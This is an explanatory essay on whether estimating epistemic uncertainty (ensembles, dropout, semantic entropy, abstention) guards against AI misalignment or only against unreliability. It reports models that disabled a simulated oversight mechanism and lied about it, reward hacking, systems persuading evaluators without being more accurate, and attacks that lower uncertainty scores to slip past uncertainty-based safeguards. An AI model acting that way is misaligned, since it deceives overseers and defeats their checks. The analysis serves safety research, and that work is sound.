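# Does Estimating Epistemic Uncertainty Address AI Misalignment, or Only Reliability?

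## Epistemic uncertainty, and how an unreliable system differs from a misaligned one

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Its counterpart, aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noise or chance in whatever the model is predicting. Machine-learning researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty so that a system can hold back on inputs its training poorly prepared it for, and some regard these estimates as a tool for AI safety. Much of AI safety, though, concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues, often competently, a goal its designers did not intend. Whether estimating epistemic uncertainty helps with misalignment depends on what exactly the estimate measures.

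A delivery robot that reads house numbers with a camera can be uncertain in two ways. If mud covers half of a number plate, the number could be a 3 or an 8, and training on a million other plates would not settle which. That uncertainty is aleatoric. If a plate uses a style of numeral that never appeared in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred labelled photographs would probably remove it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds together, defines aleatoric uncertainty as whatever would remain for a person who knew the true probabilities perfectly. Even aleatoric uncertainty can shrink if someone measures something new, for example by wiping the plate and photographing it again.

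The line between epistemic uncertainty and chance depends on how the analyst sets up the problem. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss, which most people treat as pure chance but which anyone who knows the coin's full physical state can predict fairly well.

The phrase "more data could reduce" also needs a qualification. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small counterexample. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region, a single hidden bit determines every label. By the field's standard measure, a model's uncertainty about labels in the second region is entirely epistemic. One example from that region would reveal the bit, but no number of examples from the first region would reduce the uncertainty. "More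 data" therefore has to include data of a different kind from what the developers already have, which also matters when the missing knowledge concerns a goal.

### Measuring the epistemic part

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and many settings of the weights fit the same training data. A Bayesian treatment considers each setting a hypothesis, gives it a probability before training, and updates that probability on the data. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. If settings that remain probable give different answers for some input, the data have not settled which answer is correct.

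Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of realistic size. A common substitute is an ensemble, several models that developers train for the same task and whose disagreement serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The standard way to turn disagreement into a number uses entropy. For a yes/no question on which a model gives "yes" the probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

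It reaches 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 when the model is certain either way. For an ensemble of M models, with p̄ as their average prediction, the decomposition is

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The entropy of the models' average prediction is the total uncertainty. It equals the average entropy of their individual predictions, which represents the aleatoric part, plus the mutual information I, which represents the epistemic part. One can read I as how much an observer would expect to learn about which model is right by seeing the true answer. If all the models agree, the true answer cannot favour one over another, so I is zero.

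Four models and one yes/no question are enough to see how this behaves:

| Probability of "yes" from each of four models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 (the true answer is "no") | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When every model gives 0.5, the ensemble agrees that the question is a toss-up. When two models are certain of "yes" and two are certain of "no", the average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but all of it comes from disagreement. When the models differ but each is hesitant, as in the 0.6/0.4 case, mutual information stays low despite real disagreement. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), describes this weakness.

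The last row is the most important. All four models are wrong and nearly certain, and the epistemic part is exactly zero. This is a shared error, meaning that every member of the ensemble is wrong in the same direction. The decomposition doesn't use the true answer, so it would produce the same numbers if all four models were right with the same confidence.

In practice researchers obtain the spread of predictions in several ways.

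- **Dropout at test time.** Dropout randomly switches off units of a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on afterwards, ran the same input through the network repeatedly and used the variation in the outputs.
- **Ensembles.** Developers train several networks, commonly five, from different random starting points and compare their predictions.
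- **Repeated sampling of answers.** With a language model, one puts the same question many times and measures how much the answers vary, in their wording or (as in the method called semantic entropy) in their meaning.

All of these go beyond the probability that a single network assigns to its answer. Gal and Ghahramani warned that users often mistake that probability for confidence, even though a network can output a probability close to 1 for an input far from all its training data.

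None of the three methods measures the posterior directly. Ensembles perform best in the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, though their advantage narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, because its variants all stay close to one solution. Repeated sampling usually draws on one fixed model, so it shows how consistent that model is but not what a differently trained model would have answered.

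Young gives a stronger reason for caution. In a noisy version of the two-region example, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at about half a bit throughout training, but the estimate from an ensemble of eight small networks fell from about a third of a bit to below a thousandth. Each network had learned the best hedge available, a prediction near 0.5. The networks therefore agreed on roughly even odds, as in the first row of the table, even though one observation from the right place would have removed most of the doubt. This is a toy problem in which training drives every network to the same solution. Ensembles trained once on a single dataset can instead overestimate epistemic uncertainty, with disagreement that mostly reflects how widely the starting weights varied.

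The aleatoric and epistemic parts also don't always measure what they are named for. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) discusses experiments in which the aleatoric score detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic score, and the epistemic score predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric score. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) points to results in which the aleatoric score detected unfamiliar inputs better than the epistemic score, the reverse of what the theory predicts. It seems safest to treat a reported epistemic uncertainty as a measure of disagreement among a particular set of predictions, and to ask each time how the researchers obtained that set.

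### From a number to a decision

An uncertainty estimate affects what a system does only if there is a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule is abstention, where the system declines to answer or act when its uncertainty passes a threshold. Deferral is abstention in which a person or another system decides the case instead. Gal and Ghahramani suggested, for example, that a post office sorting letters by zip code might pass the uncertain ones to a human. A stricter threshold leaves the system with fewer cases and, if the uncertainty estimate is informative, a lower error rate on them.

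Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right, helps in setting the threshold. If the robot is well calibrated and reads a thousand house numbers at 90% confidence, about nine hundred of the readings should be correct. But calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases. Gillis and Trappenberg note that a model that is well calibrated on familiar data can be confidently wrong once the data change. Calibration also doesn't measure how easily the right observation would settle the question, so the hedged prediction in Young's example passes every calibration check without showing this.

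### The lost robot and the wrong address

Suppose a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel. It may have been heading for the right address and got lost. This is a reliability failure, meaning a harmful mistake by a system whose goal is the intended task. Or it may have driven quickly, avoided every obstacle and left the parcel at an address nobody asked for. If its training taught it to go to that address, the robot is misaligned. A better map helps with the first failure but not the second, because the misaligned robot would use it to reach the wrong address sooner.

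*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. This requires neither an inner desire nor an internal representation of the goal. One of the paper's experiments resembles the example of the two robots. An agent had learned, by earning rewards, to visit coloured spheres in the correct order while an expert bot showed the way. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot and collected one penalty after another. Standing still would have earned roughly zero, so the agent scored worse when it failed competently than when it got stuck.

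This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new situations. The rewards in the experiment were correct throughout. In reward hacking, the score has errors, which the system exploits to score highly instead of doing what the score was meant to measure. The score often comes from a reward model, which developers train on human judgements to rate another model's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that found a related weakness of feedback. Training on human ratings made systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but didn't make the answers any more correct.

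Misaligned behaviour can include deception, wherever the system's goal came from. The same report defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own objectives. The definition does not assume conscious intent. In one laboratory test the report describes, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is a problem for safeguards that rely on a system's stated confidence, because a system can also make false statements about how sure it is.

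Several bodies of work separate unreliability from misalignment in roughly this way. Bengio and colleagues put fabricated legal citations and failed arithmetic under reliability, and discuss misalignment under loss of control. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues distinguish "mistakes" from misalignment by whether the system knows that the developer did not intend the harm. An agent makes a mistake if it overloads a power line because it has no information about overdue maintenance, but it is misaligned if it gives overseers persuasive answers it knows to be false. The paper uses "know" very broadly, so even a bias absorbed from training, with no concealment, can count as misalignment.

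Other writers use "alignment" more broadly, which explains some of the confusion about what uncertainty estimates are for. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) identifies a common usage in which an AI is aligned if it does what people want. In that sense, any gain in reliability is a gain in alignment, so uncertainty estimates that make a system more reliable also make it more aligned by definition. The narrower sense is closer to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's definition of misaligned behaviour, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports as unintended behaviour that arises "specifically in virtue of problems with an AI system's objectives". Whether uncertainty estimates help with alignment is an open question only in this narrower sense.

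A drawback of the narrower sense is that a single bad outcome cannot show which failure occurred. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) objects that if people work out the designers' intention only after the harm, almost any failure will look like misalignment. A parcel left on the wrong doorstep could be the result of either unreliability or misalignment. To tell them apart, people have to specify the intended address in advance and then vary the conditions, as the experimenters did with the spheres.

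### Four cases, and where they run together

A system's goal and its confidence can vary separately. In the table below, "sure" means the uncertainty estimate is below the abstention threshold, and "unsure" means it is above the threshold.

| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right goal** | The robot drives to the right address, or makes a confident mistake if its map is wrong. Nothing stops it. | The robot is lost. It halts and calls the depot. |
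| **Wrong goal** | The robot drives straight to the wrong address. Nothing stops it. | On its way to the wrong address, the robot meets a junction unlike any in its training. It halts and calls the depot. |

Abstention acts only in the right-hand column, where the robot is uncertain. It plainly works for the lost robot. In the case below, it also stops a misaligned robot, but that robot is unsure which way to turn at the junction, not whether it has the right address. A dispatcher who checks only the junction will send it on to the wrong address. The hard case is the robot that is sure of the wrong address, because it has no doubt that would make it abstain.

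*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) tries to measure the mix of failures by splitting each model's error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. It generally uses at least 30 samples per question. The paper interprets bias as systematic pursuit of the wrong objective and variance as incoherence. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned, and the paper infers that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The split measures consistency, but many of the questions tested science and general knowledge, where a model that repeats the same false belief every time counts as biased even if nothing is wrong with its goal. The split between bias and variance therefore follows the table's columns (sure or unsure) at least as closely as its rows.

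The rows can also overlap, because a wrong goal can itself result from mistaken generalization. *Goal Misgeneralization* classes goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures, and another of its experiments shows why. An agent in a simple grid world earned rewards for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. Shields gave protection but no reward. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

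More varied data removed the wrong goal, so the failure involved missing knowledge of the kind in Young's example. Within the short episodes, "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" both did well. This is the best reason to think that estimating epistemic uncertainty might address misalignment. If some members of an ensemble learned one goal and some the other, they would disagree as soon as the last monster was gone. If training pushed them all towards the same unintended goal, they would agree, and the estimated uncertainty would stay near zero. Experiments could test which of these happens, for instance with the CoinRun agents, which ran to the coin's usual place after researchers had moved it.

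## Stating the safety claim and the assumptions it rests on

Yarin Gal, who developed the dropout estimate with Zoubin Ghahramani, argued for estimating uncertainty as a safety method in his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016). He made the argument mostly through examples in the opening chapter, *The Importance of Knowing What We Don't Know*.

In one of Gal's examples, a physician relies on a specialist's reading of a scan and on how sure the specialist is. If software analyzes the scan first and the scan shows a structure absent from the software's training data, its suggestion may be little better than a guess, yet it can still sway the specialist. Gal's remedy is to tell the specialist when the software's suggestion is this unreliable.

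Another is the first fatal crash involving an assisted-driving system, in which a component failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. Gal suggested that a component able to detect its own uncertainty could alert the driver to take over steering. This assumes the component would have been uncertain about the trailer.

The last group of examples includes nuclear plants and high-frequency trading. Developers of a rule-based system can sometimes prove before deployment that the program works as intended, but Gal thought they could not do this for systems that learn from data. He proposed treating uncertain outputs as special cases and passing them to a person, or to a slower and more elaborate model.

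Gal used "AI safety" to discuss models trained on labelled examples, where wrong outputs could endanger people. He distinguished this from work, mostly on agents that learn from rewards, that tries to stop agents from exploiting flaws in the learning process, for example by reward hacking. The wrong outputs he discussed are reliability failures, so the thesis could be right about all its examples without addressing misalignment.

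### Acting on uncertainty without handing over

A year later, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) extended the driving example to a chain of software components. A perception component identifies what is on the road, a prediction component forecasts how it will move, and a decision component steers and brakes. If each component passes on only its best guess, the decision component can receive an early mistake with no indication that it might be wrong. The paper proposes that every component accept probabilities as input and pass them on as output.

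Its main example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path. The perception component detects the car but misses its indicator and doesn't recognize that it is in the turning lane. Suppose the perception component gives a 20% chance that the car is in the turning lane, and half of all cars in that lane would cut across. The prediction component then calculates a 10% chance of an obstruction, which is ample reason to brake. If the perception component had passed on only "not turning", the calculated chance would have been zero.

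This is a stronger proposal than abstention, because it needs neither a threshold nor a person on call. It does need someone to say what the car should care about. McAllister and colleagues recommend Bayesian decision theory, in which a system chooses the action with the best expected result according to a given utility function. They point out that a car built only to avoid collisions would never move, so its designers have to weigh safety against getting somewhere. The probabilities describe the road, and the designers have already settled the goal. (Some researchers make the system uncertain about the goal itself, which is a different design.)

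The paper also describes limitations as of 2017. The available approximations could underestimate uncertainty, errors from several approximations could accumulate along the chain, and the paper's authors knew of no work on passing uncertainty from perception into the prediction of how a scene will develop.

### An ideal model that is never confidently wrong

The boldest version of the claim is a theorem about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model go wrong, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a model meeting two conditions cannot be fooled into a confident mistake by such an input.

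The proof concerns yes/no classification with unambiguous training labels. Call a prediction confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε, where ε might be 0.1. The conditions are:

1. The model gives every training example its correct label with certainty, and also every variant of an example that ought to keep the same label (a shifted photograph of a cat, say).
2. Outside a small neighbourhood around each of those points, the model's epistemic uncertainty, measured as the mutual information I, is greater than H(ε).

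Any input is either inside one of the neighbourhoods or outside all of them. Inside, the model's output changes too little to alter the label, so the prediction stays correct. Outside, the total uncertainty H(p) is at least as large as its epistemic part, which gives

H(p) ≥ I > H(ε)

and therefore ε < p < 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, H(ε) is about 0.47 bits, and any input with more epistemic uncertainty than that gets a probability between 10% and 90%. The model is either right or visibly unsure.

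The safety claim rests mainly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the property that a safeguard would need to demonstrate. Gal and Smith say they have not proved that such a model exists. The first condition matters more for misalignment. The theorem does not cover a model that treats two situations as equivalent when the intended task requires distinguishing them, and an agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone seems to be making that kind of mistake.

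Gal and Smith then tested how close real networks come to the ideal. For near-exact inference they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method of sampling from the posterior that is practical only for small networks. On synthetic images of digits, an attack changed the labels of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the Bayesian one. Random noise of the same size changed 23% for the Bayesian network. Dropout did worse, and its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where the estimate fell to zero. The researchers searched for these holes to generate meaningless images, and a dropout network classified about three-quarters of them with over 90% confidence, though there were only 15 images. They concluded that the field needed better inference.

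Later work casts doubt on whether better inference is enough. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, by Carbone and colleagues (2020), added a proof that Bayesian networks in an idealised limit resist attacks that follow the model's gradients, and reported experiments that seemed to confirm it. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) reran those experiments and found errors in the code. After they corrected the errors, accuracy under attack for networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo fell from the reported 97% to about 2%. They also corrected errors in a companion paper by Smith and Gal on detecting adversarial images, and found that epistemic uncertainty then detected the images no better than chance. They do not dispute Carbone and colleagues' theory, and their corrections do not overturn Gal and Smith's theorem.

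Feng and colleagues also built an attack that first makes the answer wrong and then lowers the uncertainty. They mixed attacked and clean images in equal numbers, rejected the most uncertain images first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Images of clothing |
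|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 60% | 41% |
| Dropout | 27% | 29% |

Better inference helped, but on the clothing images even the near-exact method was worse than rejecting at random. These scores use total uncertainty because the researchers had found no advantage in the epistemic part. For dropout on the digits, an attack that targeted only the answers, not the uncertainty, lowered the score to 25%.

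### How far the claim now reaches

Advocates have since extended the argument to language models. In *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning Is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) asked two chatbots whether the formula for sulfuric acid was that of osmium tetroxide. Both said yes, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%. The paper argues that Bayesian methods could reduce the risk from such confident errors, and that in safety-critical work a system should defer to a human expert when its uncertainty is high. It also suggests that the methods could help against adversarial attacks and jailbreaks. Tim Rudner, one of the 25 authors, is also a lead author of *Attacking Bayes*, so this suggestion is best read as a hope for future methods. The main obstacle the paper names is the computation required, since even a modest ensemble means training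 and running several large language models.

More recent statements mostly keep to reliability. A July 2025 article on the software company Neptune's blog (Neptune, 2025) restates the position paper's case using the example of a faulty medical prediction, and blames researchers' habit of judging models by accuracy alone. The announcement of an October 2025 workshop, MBZUAI's *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, lists calibrated uncertainty and the avoidance of catastrophic failures among the things large models still lack. Miani's (2026) doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, returns to the example of the trailer and the sky and says that quantified uncertainty "might" have prevented the crash. Miani also concedes that Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers"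 when researchers try to scale it up.

Yoshua Bengio made a much wider claim in a 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. He proposed using Bayesian posteriors to derive numerical safety guarantees, and presented this as a direction for alignment itself.

An exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2022 addressed whether the narrow claim extends that far. Marius Hobbhahn had started a doctorate in Bayesian machine learning believing that it mattered for AI safety, and *What is the role of Bayesian ML for AI alignment/safety?* (2022) explains why that belief faded. Hobbhahn argued that transformative AI would probably come from very large networks, which take a lot of compute to make Bayesian, and that the resulting uncertainty estimates weren't very good. Bayesian versions of new systems therefore arrived years late. Hobbhahn's last reason would hold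 even if these problems were solved, because quantifying that a powerful system is unaligned would not align it.

Sebastian Farquhar, an Oxford researcher who had begun a doctorate for the same reason, shared many of these doubts but thought the original motivation still held. Farquhar replied that approximate methods have big flaws, but that probability describes the correct way to learn from evidence, and "an awful lot of failure modes for AGI involve dangerous mistaken generalization". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human breadth of ability.) Another commenter, Vanessa, pointed out that some alignment proposals rely on confidence thresholds to avoid catastrophic errors, and so need good uncertainty estimates.

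Hobbhahn's last reason seems too strong. A reliable warning of misalignment would not repair the system, but it would give people grounds to keep it switched off, which would be very valuable. It is harder to establish that an uncertainty estimate would give this warning. Farquhar's reply makes this plausible for goal misgeneralization, but it doesn't show that the system would be uncertain when it generalized wrongly.

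In a later overview, *The role of Bayesian ML in AI safety*, Hobbhahn wrote that most academic work on robust generalization concerns capabilities, and that a system whose capabilities carry over to new situations while its goals do not is "a recipe for failure". Hobbhahn expected the biggest long-run risks to come from deception and from failures of inner alignment (the match between the goal a system learns and the goal its training was meant to instil), and thought Bayesian methods had little to offer on either. Hobbhahn also wrote that an advanced system may be a patchwork of modules, and that the whole may not handle uncertainty correctly even if each module does so for its own task.

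### Four premises

For abstention or deferral to prevent harm, all of the following have to hold:

1. Harmful acts are ones the system is unsure about.
2. The uncertainty estimate detects this.
3. The estimate stays accurate when something optimizes against it.
4. Whoever receives the case decides better than the system would have.

One weak step limits how much harm the whole safeguard can prevent. Suppose the system is unsure about 60% of the harmful acts it would otherwise commit, the estimate flags 80% of those, and the recipient stops 70% of the flagged ones. The safeguard then prevents about a third of the harmful acts (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7). Optimization against the estimate would lower the 80%. If a misaligned system is unsure about only 2% of its harmful acts, 98% would get through even if the estimate and the recipient were perfect.

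**The safety claim assumes that harmful acts are uncertain ones.** Whether this holds depends on the task and the training data, whatever estimator the developers choose. McAllister and colleagues describe epistemic uncertainty as a measure of "familiarity". A self-driving car that meets an overturned lorry for the first time probably fits the assumption. A trading program that has manipulated the same market ten thousand times does not, because its next trade is harmful but familiar.

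For reliability failures, researchers could collect harmful mistakes and check whether models that fit the training data equally well disagree about them. Mistakes shared by all the models would count against the premise. For misalignment, the premise would be supported if separately trained agents disagreed when the intended goal and a rival goal require different acts. The premise fails almost by definition for the misalignment described in the Google DeepMind paper, where a system knows that its developer did not intend the harm.

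**The estimate detects the uncertainty.** Testing this assumption means comparing a practical estimate with the doubt that the evidence warrants. On small problems, researchers can check the estimate against near-exact inference, which is how Gal and Smith found holes in dropout's uncertainty estimates. On large problems, they have to rely on outcomes. A threshold fixed in advance would be good evidence if it caught most harmful mistakes on kinds of input not used to choose it, without flagging so many harmless cases that people stopped paying attention. Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs would be evidence against the assumption. Some estimates are not meant to cover every error. Semantic entropy, for example, excludes errors that a model makes consistently.

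The estimate also has to concern the right question, unlike the delivery robot's doubt at the junction.

**The estimate survives optimization.** Passing ordinary tests is weak evidence for this, because those tests aren't designed to find cases where the estimate fails. Stronger evidence would come from attackers who know how the estimate works, try hard to produce harmful acts with low uncertainty, and fail. One easy, repeatable success refutes the premise for the method attacked, and Feng and colleagues had such successes against every Bayesian method they tried. Their attackers had full access to the models, which outsiders often lack. But a training process that rewards a system for completing tasks while its measured uncertainty stays low could create similar pressure without anyone intending an attack.

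**The recipient decides better.** The natural test is to assign flagged cases at random to either the recipient or the system and compare the results, including any harm from delay. The premise fails if people do no better than the system, or simply approve what it proposes. Gal's medical example illustrates this risk, since a bad suggestion can sway the specialist.

Time is another constraint. McAllister and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 metres per second and using a laser sensor with a range of about 100 metres can usefully predict no more than 3.3 seconds ahead. If the car alerts its driver at the limit of that range, the driver has about three seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel.

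## Measuring what abstention gains

Researchers have measured abstention most thoroughly in question answering, where they can mark a language model's short answers right or wrong. They can then count both the wrong answers and the correct ones that a threshold blocks.

### Setting a threshold and reading the result

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard procedure for deciding when a model should abstain. Developers give each answer a risk score and decide what error rate they will accept. They then use a set-aside group of questions with known answers to find the most permissive threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within that target, and apply the threshold to new questions.

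Coverage is the share of questions a system still answers when it can abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Neither means much alone, since a system that answers one easy question and declines the rest can have a selective risk of zero.

Checking that a system meets a strict error target takes many test questions. A system with a true error rate of 3% would answer 100 held-out questions without a mistake about one time in twenty. Ruling out an error rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake.

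Most papers compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random ranking gives 0.5. The AUROC covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use, so a good value doesn't guarantee good results at a strict threshold.

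The area under the rejection-accuracy curve (AURAC) is closer to what a user would notice. Rejection accuracy at 80% is the model's accuracy on the 80% of questions where it is most confident, and the AURAC averages this accuracy over all percentages. If the uncertainty score is useless, accuracy is the same at every percentage, so a model that is right 95% of the time still gets an AURAC of about 0.95. AURAC values are therefore only worth comparing for the same model on the same questions.

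### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy is the best-known method for deciding when a language model should abstain. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Nature, 2024). Yarin Gal is the senior author, and the lead author, Sebastian Farquhar, also defended Bayesian methods in the forum exchange with Hobbhahn.

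The method is designed to detect confabulations, which the paper defines as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when given identical instructions to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gave KRAS G12D.

Variation in wording is a poor sign of this. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings but one answer, and an entropy calculated over strings (naive entropy) treats them as disagreement. Semantic entropy removes that effect in four steps:

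1. **Sample answers.** Put the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The main experiments used ten samples.
2. **Group them by meaning.** Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. **Sum the probabilities.** The model assigns a probability to every answer it generates. Add these up within each group, then rescale so that the groups total 1. If the probabilities are unavailable, use the share of samples in each group instead.
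4. **Take the entropy.** With p(c) as the probability of group c, semantic entropy is −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c).

Suppose ten answers to a question about when a bridge opened split into five for 1931, three for 1932 and two for 1937. Using shares, the entropy is

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 ≈ 1.49 bits

Now suppose all ten answers are 1932, but the bridge opened in 1931. The answers form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0 bits, the same as it would be if all ten were correct.

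Farquhar and colleagues do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A vague question such as "Who won the cup?" can produce high semantic entropy in a model that knows the winner of every cup, because the question doesn't specify which cup. Semantic entropy is therefore a rough guide to what a model doesn't know.

Grouping can also go wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The method put them in separate groups, so it flagged a correct answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, Gal's research group at Oxford, describes the opposite mistake, in which the grouping step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames.

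### The 2024 results

The main experiments used six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five sets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. This gave 30 combinations of task and model. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some sets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

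| Method | How it scores doubt | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of meanings | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its own sampled answers and gives a probability that the main one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier learns to predict mistakes from the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

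An AUROC of 0.79 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the score identifies the wrong one about four times in five. The average was similar across model families and sizes. Embedding regression did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training on examples of right and wrong answers.

In a further test, GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people. The researchers split the text into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much new answers to those questions varied. Semantic entropy again had the best AUROC and AURAC, although P(True) gave slightly better accuracy once more than a fifth of the claims were discarded.

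These experiments counted every wrong answer as an error, including kinds the method cannot detect, so the results also show that many of these models' mistakes were arbitrary. OATML estimated that catching them took roughly ten times as much computation as a plain answer.

### The errors it leaves behind

OATML, the group that invented semantic entropy, lists three kinds of failure the method won't catch: a model trained into wrong facts or a wrong style of reasoning, training that doesn't carry over to a new setting, and "deliberate" deception. In the Nature paper, Farquhar and colleagues also exclude models whose training objectives systematically produce dangerous behaviour. They expect all of these to need separate solutions.

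Farquhar made the point more strongly in the University of Oxford's news release, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, saying that the most dangerous AI failures come "when a system does something bad but is confident and systematic". Goal misgeneralization and deception both fit that description, so semantic entropy is, by its inventors' own account, a tool for reliability.

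A made-up example shows what this does to the errors that remain. A model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. Of the mistakes, 140 are arbitrary and 60 are consistent, meaning that the model repeats them every time. The threshold rejects 150 answers:

| | Before | Rejected | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 800 | 40 | 760 |
| Arbitrary errors | 140 | 110 | 30 |
| Consistent errors | 60 | 0 | 60 |
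| All answers | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Error rate | 20% | | 10.6% |

Coverage is 85%, and the error rate has almost halved. For a company answering customers' questions, this is an excellent result if whoever receives the rejected cases handles them well. But consistent errors now make up 67% of the remaining errors, up from 30% before. Even a perfect detector of arbitrary errors would leave 60 consistent errors in 860 answers, or 7%, and a stricter threshold would then mostly discard right answers.

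The benefit is even smaller if consistent errors do more damage than arbitrary ones. If each does ten times as much, the threshold reduces total damage by only about 15%.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors from four models on two sets of questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 matched the model's main answer in meaning. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The gap is partly a result of the method, because the researchers sorted errors by whether the answers agreed, and semantic entropy measures how much they disagree.

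Their comparison of model sizes is more informative. In the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. This shift would lower the AUROC of semantic entropy even if the method detected inconsistent errors as well as ever. Suppose it separated inconsistent errors perfectly from right answers but could not tell self-consistent errors from right answers at all. Its AUROC would then fall from 0.85 to 0.67 as the self-consistent share of errors rose from 30% to 67%.

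Tan and colleagues also found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led the larger Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. An ensemble of different models could therefore expose many mistakes that repeated sampling of one model misses, though not the mistakes the models share. Adding a classifier that used a second model's internal activations improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models tested. These errors were factual, and separately trained models might share an unintended goal more often than they share a factual error.

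### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

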